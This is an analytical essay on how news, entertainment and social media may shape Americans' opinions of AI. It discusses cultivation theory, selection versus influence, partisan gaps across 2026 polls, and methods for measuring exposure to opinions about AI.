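*Media cultivation of public outlooks on artificial general intelligence* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on cultivation theory, which holds that people who see a great deal of a medium gradually come to share its picture of the world. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The theory separates people's factual estimates, such as when a technology will arrive, from their attitudes and feelings about it. The paper's subtitle refers to "diverging cognitive and emotional pathways" for news and entertainment,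 so measuring only total media use could hide two different relationships. The abstract describes an association between exposure and outlook, which could have more than one cause.

### Choosing a source or being changed by it

A single survey cannot show whether a website changes its readers' opinions of AI or attracts people who already hold those opinions. Suppose that 60% of a technology website's readers support AI, compared with 40% of people who don't read it. The website may have persuaded 20 of every 100 readers to support AI. But the same figures would result if, among 100 supporters and 100 opponents, 60 supporters and 40 opponents chose to read the site and nobody changed their mind. A third factor, such as a job in software, could also make people both read the site and like AI.

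Yan and colleagues' result has the same weakness. Watching election news on television may have made people anxious, or people who were already anxious about the election may have watched more of it.

Brewer and colleagues' second interview makes their evidence stronger, because it let them compare people who had given similar answers in March. Anybody who already liked AI and followed the news for that reason would have started with a higher score, and the analysis allows for that. Three problems remain:

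- Three questions measure an attitude imperfectly. If enthusiasts tended to follow the news and their March answers understated their enthusiasm, part of what looks like a change by the autumn was there from the start.
- People who love gadgets may follow technology news and also warm to AI over time, whatever the news reports.
- The published analysis uses news habits from March only, so it cannot show whether people who liked AI in March went on to follow more technology news.

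The 2020 study is moderate evidence that technology news had a small effect on general support for AI. It gives no direct evidence about echo chambers, because people who follow technology news more often do not necessarily follow a one-sided selection of it.

A reader's choice of news outlet could matter more where outlets disagree about AI. *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that conservative newspapers in South Korea tend to emphasise the benefits of AI and progressive ones its risks. A reader there who picks a newspaper for its politics may also adopt its view of AI, but showing this would require data on readers' beliefs about AI before and after they chose the newspaper.

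### Opinion and party

In 2026 polls, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions about AI was small on some questions and large on others. We would expect the two groups to hold very different opinions if Americans heard about AI mainly through partisan channels that disagreed.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen Americans, leaving out polls of volunteers from online panels. All five found more negative than positive views of AI. In the Pew Research Center's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent chose the middle answer.

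The party gap was much wider in a September poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent overall held that view. An October poll for ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) asked about particular risks. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found one of the widest gaps, although YouGov uses the kind of volunteer panel that Roser left out.

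| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% | 7 | Roser |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | 68% | 55% | 13 | ABC News |
| AI is bad for society | 63% | 47% | 16 | ABC News |
| High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | 16 | ABC News |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow |
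| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 | YouGov |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | 66% | 36% | 30 | ABC News |

A person's party only weakly predicts their general opinion of AI. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, guessing that everyone thought AI was bad for society would be right 55 per cent of the time. Knowing each person's party would raise that only to 57 per cent, because Republicans were almost evenly split. On economic inequality, knowing each person's party would raise accuracy from 51 to 65 per cent.

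The parties seem to differ most on AI questions that involve issues they already disagreed about. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of each party wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but the parties differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adults in which more people in both parties expected AI to harm film, music and other creative arts than to help them. More Republicans expected AI to have a positive effect on how well government works than a negative one (32 to 22 per cent), while more Democrats expected a negative effect (37 to 17 per cent).

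The difference between the parties has also reversed. In 2020, Brewer and colleagues found that Republicans were slightly more opposed to AI than Democrats. By 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans, and President Trump, a Republican, had called warnings about AI a "hoax". Some people may have adopted the views of their party's leaders, but the polls can't show how many.

### Agreement without variety

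Americans' opinions of AI do not divide neatly by party, but this does not show that Americans hear both sides of the argument. If nine in ten of the opinions that reach everybody are critical, Democrats and Republicans may well agree, and members of both parties will rarely have heard a good case for AI. Nor would a gap between the parties prove that Americans don't hear both sides, since people can read the same article and judge it by different values.

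Some of this one-sidedness would arise even without algorithms or a preference for like-minded company. If 9 per cent of the American public were more excited than concerned about AI, someone with ten friends drawn at random from that public would have about a 39 per cent chance of having no friend who was more excited than concerned. An enthusiast with ten random friends would almost certainly have at least one who was more concerned than excited.

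How evenly the public appears to be divided over AI depends on the question asked. In Pew's survey, two randomly chosen people who took a side would have about a 25 per cent chance of disagreeing. In the ABC News poll, which offered no middle answer, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, so the chance was about 49 per cent. The equivalent figure on Bluesky was 12 per cent. Both surveys suggest that people would encounter a larger share of AI supporters in a random sample of Americans than on Bluesky, although a survey answer is not the same as a post.

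Evidence about the tone of media coverage of AI is mixed. The stories that Brewer and colleagues coded in 2020 leaned towards benefits. Rutgers' *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) summarises an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines that reported systematic use of alarmist language. Headlines and whole stories may differ in tone, and coverage may have changed after ChatGPT appeared. Neither study measured which stories individual people saw.

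Age also makes it hard to tell whether social media feeds shape opinions about AI. In the ABC News poll, 65 per cent of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. Young adults are the heaviest users of social media for political information, but they also have more of their working lives ahead of them and may have more to fear from automation. In the USC survey ten months earlier, the people most at ease with AI were more likely to be young, even though young people were heavy users of social media then too.

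### Measuring the variety directly

Brewer and colleagues asked how often people followed technology news, and the USC researchers asked which platforms people used. Neither question measures which opinions about AI a person encountered, or in what proportion. Brewer and colleagues recommended asking about specific programmes, platforms, accounts and conversation partners. Such questions would help but would still rely on people's memory.

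A direct measurement of the public's exposure to opinions about AI would start with a random sample, because anyone recruited through posts about AI would already be unusually interested in it. Researchers would then need a record of what appeared on each person's screen, including phone apps, and a diary for television and conversations. They would have to label each item about AI with the position it took and the question it addressed, since a person could see both sides of the argument about jobs but only one side of the argument about art. The labels should also mark posts that quote opponents to mock them.

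The record would have to cover a long period. A person who sees 250 posts a day, one in 100 of them about AI, would see 70 posts about AI in four weeks. If 30 per cent of the posts about AI that reach people like this are favourable, chance alone could put the share in one person's record between about 19 and 41 per cent. After a single week, the range would be about 9 to 51 per cent, too wide to tell a one-sided feed from a balanced one. If some of the posts took no position, the record would have to cover an even longer period.

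Researchers would also need to compare each person's feed with all the posts about AI on the platform, and with all those by the accounts the person follows. The first comparison would show how far the feed differs from what was available, and the second how much of that difference the algorithm added. Researchers should publish the full spread of results as well as the average. To distinguish people choosing posts that fit their opinions from posts changing those opinions, they would have to record feeds and opinions repeatedly, or alter some feeds at random, as the teams that studied politics on Facebook and X did.

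Pollsters could start more cheaply by adapting the kind of question that Shin analysed. They could ask people whether, in the past week, they had come across anyone arguing for AI and anyone arguing against it, and where. People would forget some of these encounters, but their answers would show whether those who dislike AI remember hearing anyone defend it.
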